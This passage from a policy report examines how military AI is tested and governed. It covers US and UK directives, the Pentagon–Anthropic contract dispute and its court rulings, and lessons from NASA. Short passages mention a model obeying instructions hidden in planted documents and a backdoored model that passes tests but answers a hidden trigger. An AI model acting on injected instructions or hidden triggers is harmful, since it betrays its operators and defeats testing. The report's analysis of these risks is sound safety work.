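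| How a team can depart from the rules | by assessing and managing the extra risk | with a waiver from the deputy secretary for urgent military need |
| Who supports or checks the approvers | senior AI officers and a central policy unit | a working group and the operational test office |

Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, don't need the senior review. Neither do supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks, provided that they fire at objects such as missiles rather than people. The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons or anything that isn't a weapon system, so the three officials may never review software that only suggests targets, like the algorithm reportedly behind the American strike on a school. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from finding a target to attacking it as a weapon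 system, which would close much of this gap.

Critics have complained from both sides. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) called the directive "an inadequate response" to the legal and ethical dangers. Lawfare reported that some Pentagon leaders had seen the earlier version as a bureaucratic barrier to building autonomous weapons at all. Both complaints can be right, because a vague review may deter a cautious officer yet fail to stop a determined one.

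Outsiders see less of this system than of the British one. The working group that prepares the reviews is made up entirely of government employees and serving members of the military from offices inside the department. The directive does not require the Pentagon to publish approvals, refusals or waivers.

### A smaller test office and a faster timetable

The Pentagon does have an internal overseer, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created the post in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to report honestly on weapons they wanted to buy. Operational tests are trials of a weapon in realistic conditions, with ordinary soldiers and a simulated enemy. Under Directive 3000.09, the director oversees the standards for operational tests of autonomous weapons, approves the test plans for the largest programmes, and judges whether the weapons under the office's oversight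 have met the standards.

In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said that the office did redundant work and that the change would save about $300 million a year. The services still run most tests themselves, but the cut leaves fewer people to check their results, just as the services acquire more autonomous weapons. There is an uncomfortable parallel with the Nimrod, where a ministry under pressure to save money also reduced its safety oversight, and the effects took years to appear.

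In a June 2026 memorandum on military and intelligence AI, President Trump told Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and review it every year after that. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version by early December, though it may have finished one.

A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth that a hurried rewrite could endanger American and allied troops. He asked how the department would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or left less room for human judgement. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden administration's policies, told Breaking Defense that there was "a lot more continuity here than change" and that it made sense to update the rules as the technology changed. His view fits the memorandum's wording, but most of the safeguards will depend on the unpublished directive.

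The memorandum did settle accountability for AI, which it places in the military chain of command and not with outside regulators (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*). The military is also moving quickly. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on December 2 that officials had set early deadlines for a new autonomous warfare command, two months after Hegseth proposed it.

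### A failure rate and a benchmark score

The AI Now Institute thinks the tests themselves have become weaker. AI companies usually assess a model with capability evaluations and red-teaming, in which people attack the model to find its faults. The institute calls both "a weak substitute" for the military's established testing, which checks whether a particular system is fit for a particular purpose. Its approach comes from the nuclear industry, where engineers since the Cold War have had to state how much risk is tolerable and then show that a design stays below that level. In its view, talk of an arms race with China has become an excuse to skip that step.

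An invented air-defence system makes the difference concrete. Its software labels approaching aircraft as hostile or civilian, and the worst mistake would be to call an airliner hostile. Suppose the ministry requires that this happen to no more than one airliner in 10,000, and wants to be 95 percent confident of it. If p is the highest tolerable error rate and the software makes no mistakes in n independent trials, then n has to be large enough that

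(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

With p at 0.0001, n is about 30,000, so the testers need that many realistic airliner tracks without a single error. If they get one error, they need about 47,400 tracks in all to make the same statement.

Suppose the supplier instead offers a benchmark in which the software labelled 98 percent of 1,000 aircraft correctly. That figure is an average over all kinds of aircraft. If only ten of the 1,000 were airliners, the software could have called all ten hostile and still scored 98 percent. Even a perfect score on 1,000 airliners would only show, with the same confidence, that the error rate is below about one in 330, which is 30 times the limit.

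A good red team might discover that an airliner with a broken transponder, the device that broadcasts its identity, nearly always looks hostile. The supplier can then fix the fault. But the number of faults a team finds depends partly on how long and how cleverly it looks, so nobody can tell from ten repaired faults how many remain or how often they would occur.

Setting the required error rate also means deciding how many false alarms are acceptable, which is AI Now's question, "How safe is safe enough?" If the system tracks 5,000 airliners a year, one error in 10,000 means a false alarm about every two years. An officer who catches nine errors in ten would reduce that to one in 20 years, and someone still has to decide whether that is acceptable. But an officer who has watched the software be right for months may stop looking closely, so the testers need to test the officer and the software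 together.

On paper, both governments largely agree with AI Now. The British directive, JSP 936, requires performance targets and a level of confidence that matches the risk. The American directive requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and cites a military safety standard that grades hazards by severity and likelihood. On that standard's example scale, "improbable" means less than one chance in a million over an item's life. But neither AI directive gives a failure rate of its own. Under JSP 936, each project sets its own targets, so a project under pressure could set an easy one and meet it. The Pentagon leaves minimum thresholds to one of its under secretaries.

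### Do the older standards fit general-purpose models?

Engineers who defend newer methods have a serious reply, which is that machine learning breaks the traceability that traditional software safety depends on. Traditionally, an engineer breaks down what the whole system must do into detailed requirements, then links each one to the code that carries it out and the test that checks it. Nobody writes those detailed requirements for a model that learns from data, so the links break. The British directive acknowledges this, and accepts that differences between AI and older software can make the assurance process itself risky. Cockburn and Farrow (2026) reviewed the directive's requirements in *AI Assurance in UK Defence* and described practical difficulties in applying them.

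A failure rate is harder to define for a general-purpose model. The air-defence software does one job, so it is clear what counts as a trial. A language model may both summarise intelligence reports and plan fuel deliveries, and a small change in the wording of a request can change the answer. Running thirty thousand trials of each task would be slow, and testers would have to repeat at least some of them after an update. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) partly attributes the Pentagon's slow adoption of AI to uncertainty over testing and assurance.

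The calculation above assumes that errors occur at random. But an enemy who learns that a certain radar signal fools the software will send it every time, and an error rate of one in 10,000 then offers no protection. Red-teaming is the better method here, and AI Now's summary understates its value.

Still, these points count mainly against certifying a model for every use. An army usually buys a model for a particular task, and for that task it can count trials, set a limit and test the operators. Where it can't, the British directive already bars teams from adopting AI for uses that "will simply present too much risk". If a model is hard to measure, that is a reason to give it narrower jobs. The reply does hold for low-risk work such as drafting letters, where the old methods would cost far more than the mistakes.

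One proposed compromise replaces the single number with an organised argument. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* would have teams make explicit claims about a system and collect evidence for each, from the origin of the training data to the results of security tests. Teams would keep the claims up to date while the system is in use. This suits general-purpose models well because it can combine failure rates, benchmarks and red-teaming. But it is very similar to the safety case, the kind of document that failed on the Nimrod. A safety case lets a careful reader spot a weak argument, but it is of little use if the reader has already decided that the system is safe.

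Another compromise is to compare the AI with whatever it replaces. The British directive lets a team argue that vehicle route-planning software is safe enough if it fails no more often than the people who used to plan the routes. This works because an army can count late or lost lorries. It works less well for targeting, because armies often don't know how frequently their own officers pick the wrong target.

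### Could a civilian AI safety body do better?

Britain's AISI has testers who know how frontier models fail, expertise the defence ministry says it lacks. AISI already works with the ministry's scientists, though mainly to draw on their knowledge. The ministry could ask AISI for more help without a new law, since JSP 936 requires teams that lack expertise to bring in outside organisations to supervise and train their staff.

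Security clearance is a manageable obstacle. A model trained on classified data is itself classified at the same level or higher, so AISI would need more cleared staff and secure computers to test one. It could still test the commercial version on its ordinary machines and find many of the faults the two versions share. Access is more restricted in the United States, where the Pentagon's working group takes members only from listed offices inside the department, so a tester from the Commerce Department's AI centre could not join without a rule change.

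Knowledge of how the armed forces would use a model is harder to get from AISI. AISI could discover that a model obeys instructions hidden in documents, but it could not easily tell whether an enemy would be able to plant such a document in an army's surveillance reports, or whether a tired analyst would notice. The British directive calls the gap between civilian and battlefield conditions the "military delta", and people learn about it mostly from exercises and operations. It would be sensible for AISI to test the model and for a defence regulator to test its use, with the power to refuse approval, as the military aviation authority can. This would need only the looser kinds of cooperation, shared results and seconded staff, and AISI would not have to become responsible for weapons.

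It would also need to protect the testers' independence, which being a separate organisation does not guarantee. QinetiQ was a separate company with the title of independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave criticised it for approving work it had not properly checked. AISI would be open to similar pressure if the ministry could choose which systems AISI tested and end the arrangement after an unfavourable result.

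## The Pentagon and Anthropic: safety limits set by contract

When no outside tester has to approve an army's AI, the company that sells it can still set safety limits in the contract. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had terms for the Pentagon that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal weapons that act without human involvement. In early 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop both limits. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that could endanger the systems it serves. Two courts, applying different laws, have since reached opposite results on that label.

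### "Any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI won awards at the same time (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Much of the history that follows comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out facts that the two sides mostly did not dispute.

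Anthropic's rules for the military were looser than its commercial ones, and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The two remaining bans were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce its policy.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a portal that offers commercial AI to the Pentagon's three million staff. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put similar "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. The order came in a strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.

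Hegseth also wanted soldiers to have new models within 30 days of their public release. He wrote in the memorandum that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where a model doesn't quite do what people intend. He grouped testing and certification with policies that "inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", and created a board that could waive any requirement not set by statute. The Pentagon was therefore asking suppliers to rely on its own safeguards while making many of them easier to waive.

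### The deadline and the designation

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft clauses from December to March. On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said no supplier would hold a veto over the department, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or make it supply Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest.

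Amodei refused on February 26. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated the company as a danger and the other treated its product as essential. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. The order soon affected agencies outside the dispute, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which turned down a request to use Claude.

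Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

### Who should decide how an army uses AI?

The Pentagon's main argument was about authority. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made the case more calmly for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a supplier of critical AI that "reserves control over lawful military uses". The argument is serious because voters can replace a president but not the head of Anthropic, and officers who use several companies' models could face different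 rules for each.

Michael said that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. No commander would want to depend on a company answering the phone. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. But Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use, and Michael did not identify any attempt to stop it.

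The Pentagon denied wanting to do either thing Anthropic ruled out. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. The immediate dispute was therefore more about who could rule out these uses than about any planned operation.

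Amodei agreed that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) repeated that the company supported every lawful national security use except the two. On weapons, Amodei objected mainly that frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" today. He thought that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said the Pentagon had not accepted an offer of joint research to make the models more reliable. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with what AI can do. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a model could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

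Anthropic's argument on weapons is fairly consistent with its respect for military decisions, because any careful manufacturer would decline to supply a product for a job the product can't do safely. Its argument on surveillance is harder to reconcile with that respect, because the worry is largely that Claude would be too effective. That is a political judgement, and the Pentagon had some reason to ask why Anthropic should make it.

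### What OpenAI and the others accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, the day of the deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) published some of the wording and claimed that the deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. The table compares the two companies' terms.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's published terms |
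|---|---|---|
| General rule | all lawful national security uses except two | "all lawful purposes" |
| Autonomous weapons | no lethal autonomous warfare | no independent control of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | no mass surveillance of Americans | no intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, even with purchased data |
| Safeguards in use | Anthropic cannot see or control the deployed model | OpenAI runs its own filters, in the cloud only |
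| Company staff | none who supervise military use | cleared engineers and safety researchers "in the loop" |

The clause on weapons is weaker than it looks because it applies only where some other rule already requires human control, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not ban them. OpenAI replied that its contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it signed. In the published wording, the sentence about testing gives the directive's date, January 2023, but the sentence about human control gives no date. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, an analysis by readers of that blog who studied national security law, concluded that the existing laws have wide loopholes and that the Pentagon can change many of its own rules at any time.

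OpenAI relied more on technical limits than on contract wording. It argued that a fully autonomous weapon would have to carry the model on board, which a cloud-only agreement does not allow. That would be true of a drone whose radio link the enemy has jammed, but a drone with a good connection could take its targets from a model in a distant data centre. OpenAI's filters and staff would then have to notice and stop it.

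Critics called the first version vague, and within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced additional wording on surveillance, The Intercept (2026) reported. The new text covers purchased data, the gap that Amodei had described. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. But the text bans only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking. It would not prevent a model from collecting more about Americans than its user intended, a risk Anthropic had also warned about.

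OpenAI has a good point about enforcement, since a company that runs its own filters can detect a breach and Anthropic could not. But that control over filters also makes it harder to explain the Pentagon's choice as fear of a company interfering. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, yet OpenAI kept "full discretion" over its filters, including the right to update them, which gave it more practical control over a model in use than Anthropic ever had.

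*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) uses records from a freedom of information lawsuit to show that the Pentagon also pressed for a tool with "minimal refusal rates". Such a tool isn't necessarily unsafe, because models sometimes refuse legitimate requests. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to help fix this. But a low overall refusal rate doesn't show whether a model has stopped refusing disease researchers in particular or all users.

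Google and xAI have published much less about their terms. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Hegseth's 180-day deadline had passed by then, so all three companies presumably work under some version of "any lawful use".

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two supply-chain laws, and challenges to actions under one of them go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington.

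The older law, from 2010, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier if an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system, "maliciously" add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Judge Rita Lin, in California, suspended the government's measures in the spring and ruled against most of them on August 27. She found that the whole case for the designation rested on a four-page memorandum, which Michael wrote three days after Hegseth announced the outcome. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off remotely, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It still argued that it could not trust Anthropic to keep future versions sound. Lin ruled that officials had unlawfully punished the company for criticising them in public, and that Hegseth had no power to forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. She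 noted that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

The second law, from 2018, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product in a way that denies its use, whatever the motive. On September 25 the appeals court upheld the designation under this law (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The vote was two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon could not be expected to keep using an old one forever. Unlike Lin, the majority attributed the exclusion to the refused contract term and not to Anthropic's opinions.

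The majority's reasoning is hard to limit to Anthropic, because every developer shapes its models through training. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. That description fits Claude's replacements equally well. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress was worried about deception, not about a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's successor would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

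The label under the 2018 law therefore stands, while Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the wider boycott. The Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

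Parts of the government kept working with Anthropic throughout. Lin cited news reports that the NSA had begun deploying the company's Mythos model in April, while the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, was telling the courts that Anthropic was a risk to its systems.

### Autonomous weapons: mostly a question of reliability

Testing can largely answer whether Claude picks out military targets accurately enough, but Anthropic and the Pentagon argued about it for months without an independent result that both accepted. Anthropic based its view on its own training and testing. The Pentagon and its cloud providers evaluated each new version before approving it, without Anthropic's supervision. But the Pentagon did not explain in the record it gave Judge Lin what those evaluations could detect, or why they would fail to catch a faulty update.

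A tester would first have to separate the different uses of "fully autonomous weapons". The term covers both a gun that defends a ship against missiles and a drone that hunts for soldiers in a town, and a good result for one would be little evidence about the other. Somebody would then have to set a tolerable error rate for each use. If the limit were as strict as in the air-defence example, the testers would need about 30,000 faultless trials. To finish within Hegseth's 30 days, they would have to run about 1,000 a day, which is possible in a simulator but hardly on a firing range. Such results might have shown that Anthropic's refusal was right for the drone and too broad for the ship's gun.

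Testing could also ease the appeals court's worry about new versions. The Pentagon could repeat the same trials on every update and keep the old model if the new one did worse. Deliberate sabotage would be harder to catch, because a model could behave well in every trial and still respond to a hidden trigger that no tester had tried.

Some of the dispute would remain even if the tests went well. People who think a machine should never decide to kill will still object to one that makes few mistakes, and measuring its error rate cannot settle who should answer for those mistakes. Only Congress or a treaty could impose a lasting ban.

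### Mass surveillance: mostly a question of permission

Suppose an agency buys location records from a data broker and asks a model to profile everyone who attended a protest. A tester could measure how often the model confuses two people with the same name or gathers details that nobody asked for. These faults could harm innocent people, but fixing them would make the surveillance more effective. Even a perfect test score would not settle whether the agency should be profiling protesters at all.

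That decision needs a law. Parnell said mass surveillance is illegal, and Amodei said the government can legally buy the data. They may both be right, because they probably meant different things by surveillance. OpenAI's contract now narrows the gap, but only for OpenAI's models, and the Pentagon could put the same records into another company's model.

In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. The bill would have stopped police and intelligence agencies from buying records they would otherwise need a court's permission to obtain. Even if it had become law, agencies could still have used AI to search data they already held.

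Congress has done more to limit AI in nuclear weapons than in other weapons. In the annual defence law it passed in December 2024, it declared that AI should not compromise the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's decision about using nuclear weapons. A similar law on other weapons, or on surveillance, would meet the Pentagon's main objection to Anthropic's limits, because elected politicians would have set the limits. It would also apply to every supplier.

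Polls suggest that many people would support a limit on weapons, but it is less clear how firmly. In late 2020, Ipsos surveyed about 19,000 adults in 28 countries for the campaign group now called Stop Killer Robots. It asked how they felt about the use in war of weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike drones whose targets people choose. Sixty-one percent were opposed and 21 percent in favour. The survey is six years old, and Ipsos did not ask whether a company or a government should set the limits. Michael Horowitz, who later worked on the Pentagon's policy, found in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016) that Americans became more willing to develop these weapons when they heard that other countries or armed groups were developing them. A government that wanted to relax a limit would very likely make that argument.

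### What a safety body with a military remit would have changed

In February 2026 CAISI already had an agreement to examine Anthropic's models, but nobody had asked it to judge whether the models were fit for the Pentagon's purposes.

With that job, CAISI could have given the two sides a way to settle their argument over weapons. Anthropic could have agreed to drop its ban for any use in which an independent tester found the error rate acceptably low. The company would have given up its veto, but soldiers and civilians would have kept most of the ban's protection. Neither side is known to have proposed this, and Hegseth might well have rejected it, since he objected to constraints beyond the law and wanted testing to cause fewer delays.

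The body's powers would have mattered more than its expertise. The Pentagon could have disregarded an adviser's report and still demanded "any lawful use". But if Congress had given a regulator the power to refuse approval, as Britain's Military Aviation Authority can for aircraft, using an unapproved model in a weapon would have been unlawful. "Any lawful use" would then have included a safety limit, and Anthropic would have had much less reason to insist on its own.

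A safety body would have changed little on surveillance. It could have usefully told Congress how easily a model turns scattered records into a profile. If it had also decided which surveillance was acceptable, it would have faced a version of the Pentagon's objection to Anthropic, because its technical staff would have been making a choice that belongs to elected politicians.

It would also have needed protection from the government it served. An administration that punished a supplier after a public disagreement could have done the same to a public tester, and the White House did remove CAISI's new head that April. Testers also depend on developers to tell them where a model is weak. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes how closely the military now works with the leading companies, all of which have seen what happened to Anthropic. A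 supplier that doubts whether its model can choose targets safely now has a strong commercial reason to keep quiet.

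## Civil and military space: NASA's separation from defence, and AI on spacecraft

The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over a product that soldiers and civilians both use. The United States had a similar problem with rockets in the 1950s, when the same machine could carry a warhead or a satellite. Congress dealt with it in July 1958 by passing a law that gave most space work to a new civilian agency, NASA, and left weapons and military operations to the Defense Department (NASA, *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958 (Unamended)*, 1958). NASA mainly builds and flies spacecraft and doesn't regulate other people's, so its history is a better guide to separating civilian and military organisations than to running a regulator.

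### Why the United States split its space programme

Before NASA, the armed services launched everything, and scientists had to ask for room on military rockets. But the first American satellite project was meant to look civilian, partly for a military reason. *Invitation to Struggle*, Day's essay in the NASA history *Exploring the Unknown* (Logsdon, Day and Launius, 1996), describes how a panel of scientists secretly advised President Eisenhower in 1955 to launch a small research satellite first. This would establish a right of overflight that spy satellites could later use. Officials then chose the Navy's Vanguard rocket, which had no direct link to a weapon, over one of the Army's missiles, and the CIA contributed $2.5 million to the project.

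After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, the American military services quickly proposed space plans of their own. The Air Force soon wanted nuclear rockets to supply bases on the Moon. President Eisenhower, a former general, suspected the services of trying to expand their own remits, and he first favoured a single space agency inside the Pentagon. As late as February 4, 1958, he saw no need for a civilian agency because it would duplicate work. His science adviser, James Killian, doubted that a military programme would look after civilian scientists. Vice President Richard Nixon argued that a separate civilian programme would do most for America's standing in the world.

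According to NASA, Congress was already considering bills to give the Defense Department or the Atomic Energy Commission responsibility for space. But at a White House meeting on March 5, Eisenhower and his advisers rejected both a combined programme and a purely military one. The president's staff secretary recorded the meeting in *Eisenhower and Advisers Plan a Civilian Space Agency* (Goodpaster, 1958).

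The next month, Eisenhower gave his reasons for wanting a civilian agency in *Special Message to the Congress Relative to Space Science and Exploration* (1958), and none was about safety. Exploration would add to human knowledge, it needed the help of scientists at home and abroad, and a civilian agency would show that America wanted to use space peacefully. He also expected the new agency to do research for "strictly military" purposes when the armed services needed it. The National Park Service adds a more practical motive, that the armed services' rocket programmes competed for money and staff and were often counterproductive.

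The Act gave the Defense Department activities "peculiar to or primarily associated with" weapons, military operations or national defence. Under "primarily", a mixed project goes to whichever side has the larger interest in it. The EU's AI Act uses "exclusively" in its military exemption, so a mixed product stays under the civilian rules. Congress could use the looser word because it was dividing up work rather than exempting anyone from a safety duty. The president settled doubtful cases, and Day calls the line between the two programmes "purposely blurry".

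### Shared rockets, staff and data

The Act linked NASA and the military in several ways. Each had to share information about discoveries the other could use. Other agencies could give NASA rockets and satellites free of charge, and military officers could work at NASA on loan. A liaison committee had equal numbers of members from NASA and the Defense Department, and either side could take a dispute to the president.

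NASA also absorbed much of the Army's space work. It acquired the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California in December 1958 and Wernher von Braun's rocket team in Alabama, with thousands of staff, in 1960. It used the Air Force's Atlas missile for launches, and in November 1959 it agreed with the Defense Department on how to repay the costs.

The liaison committee worked badly. Eisenhower had warned in March 1958 that committees alone were a poor way to coordinate large programmes, but Congress added this one because it worried about the connection between space technology and defence, according to *Birth of NASA*. In December 1958 NASA and Air Force officials compared plans for upper stages, the parts of a rocket that finish the journey to orbit. NASA described its Vega. The Air Force did not mention its Agena B, which it was considering for spy satellites, and later ordered its development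 without telling NASA. NASA found out gradually and cancelled Vega a year later, after the duplication had cost $16 million. Congress's auditors put most of the blame on the Air Force.

A liaison committee can't coordinate a project that one side keeps off the agenda. If an army kept quiet about a fault in an AI model, civilian testers would be in the position NASA was in. In 1960, NASA and the Pentagon replaced the committee with a coordinating board, whose importance has varied with the issue and its members. Eisenhower's *Special Message to the Congress* proposed a firmer remedy, in which the president would choose one agency to develop each new launch vehicle, regardless of who would use it.

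In April 1960 the Air Force's chief of staff, Thomas White, told his staff to cooperate fully with NASA and to send it key people, even if this meant "some Air Force dilution of technical talent". Secondments can therefore leave the lending organisation with less expertise, which is easy to overlook when a civilian body asks for help. White also wrote that NASA might eventually be combined with the military. His letter leaked, and a congressman took it to mean that White expected the military to take over NASA.

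That never happened, but the two did try to share a vehicle, the Space Shuttle. Day considers it perhaps the biggest attempt to end the duplication and writes that it "failed spectacularly". According to Day, it also made later attempts to bring the programmes together even harder. But Day found remarkable cooperation at nearly all working levels, and rivalry mainly among the people who set policy. Arrangements in which engineers share data and equipment therefore look more promising than plans that need two departments to agree on one machine.

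### What openness gained, and the reports that disappeared in 2013

The Act required NASA to spread information about its work as widely as was "practicable and appropriate", and allowed it to cooperate with other countries. NASA began a programme of foreign cooperation within six months, according to Logsdon's *The Development of International Space Cooperation*. In 1975 American astronauts docked with a Soviet spacecraft, which would have been much harder to arrange if the US Air Force had been in charge. NASA's separation from defence doesn't fully explain the flight, which went ahead even though the Soviet armed forces were deeply involved in their country's programme.

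NASA's civilian status did not fully protect its openness. In March 2013 the agency took its online library of technical reports offline after Congressman Frank Wolf complained that foreigners could find sensitive technology in it. Export controls restrict the transfer of some technology abroad even when it is unclassified. NASA restored part of the library that spring, but the Government Printing Office then blocked public access to some records it had already released while reviewers checked them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *GPO Suspends Public Access to Some NASA Records*.

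A complaint from Congress and an export law were enough to prompt a review of NASA's documents, even though no defence agency had taken control of NASA. The review covered documents that anyone could have copied years before. A detailed report on how an AI model breaks into computers might raise the same worry. An AI safety body that wants to keep publishing would do well to agree on export rules in advance, so that officials can review one doubtful report without closing its whole library.

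### What AI does in space today

Space agencies began letting software make decisions long before language models existed. From 2003, NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite ran a program that detected volcanic eruptions and floods in its pictures and scheduled follow-up pictures without instructions. In 2020, the European Space Agency (ESA) launched a small satellite with a neural network that discarded cloudy images before transmission. A mistake by either system could lose a picture or, at worst, delay a flood warning.

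A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so operators cannot steer a rover in real time. NASA's Perseverance rover photographs the ground, maps the obstacles and picks its own path. It drove about 88 percent of its distance this way in its first Martian year. In December 2025, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory had Anthropic's Claude plan the route for two drives, and checked the commands in a simulation before sending them.

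Collision avoidance is the most routine use. SpaceX's Starlink satellites take in tracking data, calculate the risk and move themselves. Much of this relies on ordinary physics rather than machine learning, which has had mixed results so far. In a 2019 ESA competition to predict how collision risks would develop, entrants found it surprisingly hard to do better than assuming the latest warning would not change.

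Errors are most dangerous in missile warning. Satellites detect the heat of a launch, and software has to distinguish it from fires and reflections. On September 26, 1983, the Soviet system mistook sunlight on clouds for launches and reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that it was a false alarm. Today's software is much more advanced, but it still has to make the same distinction. Armed forces publish little about its accuracy, so outsiders can't tell whether machine learning has made such errors less likely.

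### Why a mistake in orbit is different

Spacecraft engineers can usually respond to a software fault only by sending new software, whereas a hospital can switch off a faulty program and go back to paper. The new software can itself cause a failure. In November 1982 an update to the battery software on the Viking 1 Mars lander accidentally overwrote the data that pointed its antenna, and NASA never heard from it again. Radiation can also change the numbers in a computer's memory, including those that make up a neural network, so a model that passed every test on Earth may behave differently a year into its mission.

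Civil and military users share orbits and many satellites. In February 2009 a working satellite belonging to Iridium, a phone company whose largest customer was the Pentagon, collided with a dead Russian military satellite. A public forecast that day had put their closest approach at 584 metres. The crash left around 2,000 pieces of debris large enough to track, which threatened both civil and military satellites.

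### One close approach, worked through

An invented example shows what the software has to decide. Two satellites will pass each other in twelve hours. The forecast miss distance, d, is 500 metres. Their combined radius, R, is 10 metres, so they collide if their centres come closer than that. The forecast is uncertain by s metres, a standard deviation that for simplicity is the same in both directions across the line of approach. When R is much smaller than s, the probability of a collision is roughly

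P = R² ÷ (2s²) × e^(−d² ÷ 2s²)

NASA and ESA commonly act when the probability is above about 1 in 10,000. The table shows the result for the same 500-metre forecast with better and worse tracking.

| Uncertainty in the forecast | Probability of collision | Move the satellite? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 1 in 54 million | no |
| 200 m | 1 in 18,000 | no |
| 350 m | 1 in 6,800 | yes |
| 1,000 m | 1 in 23,000 | no |
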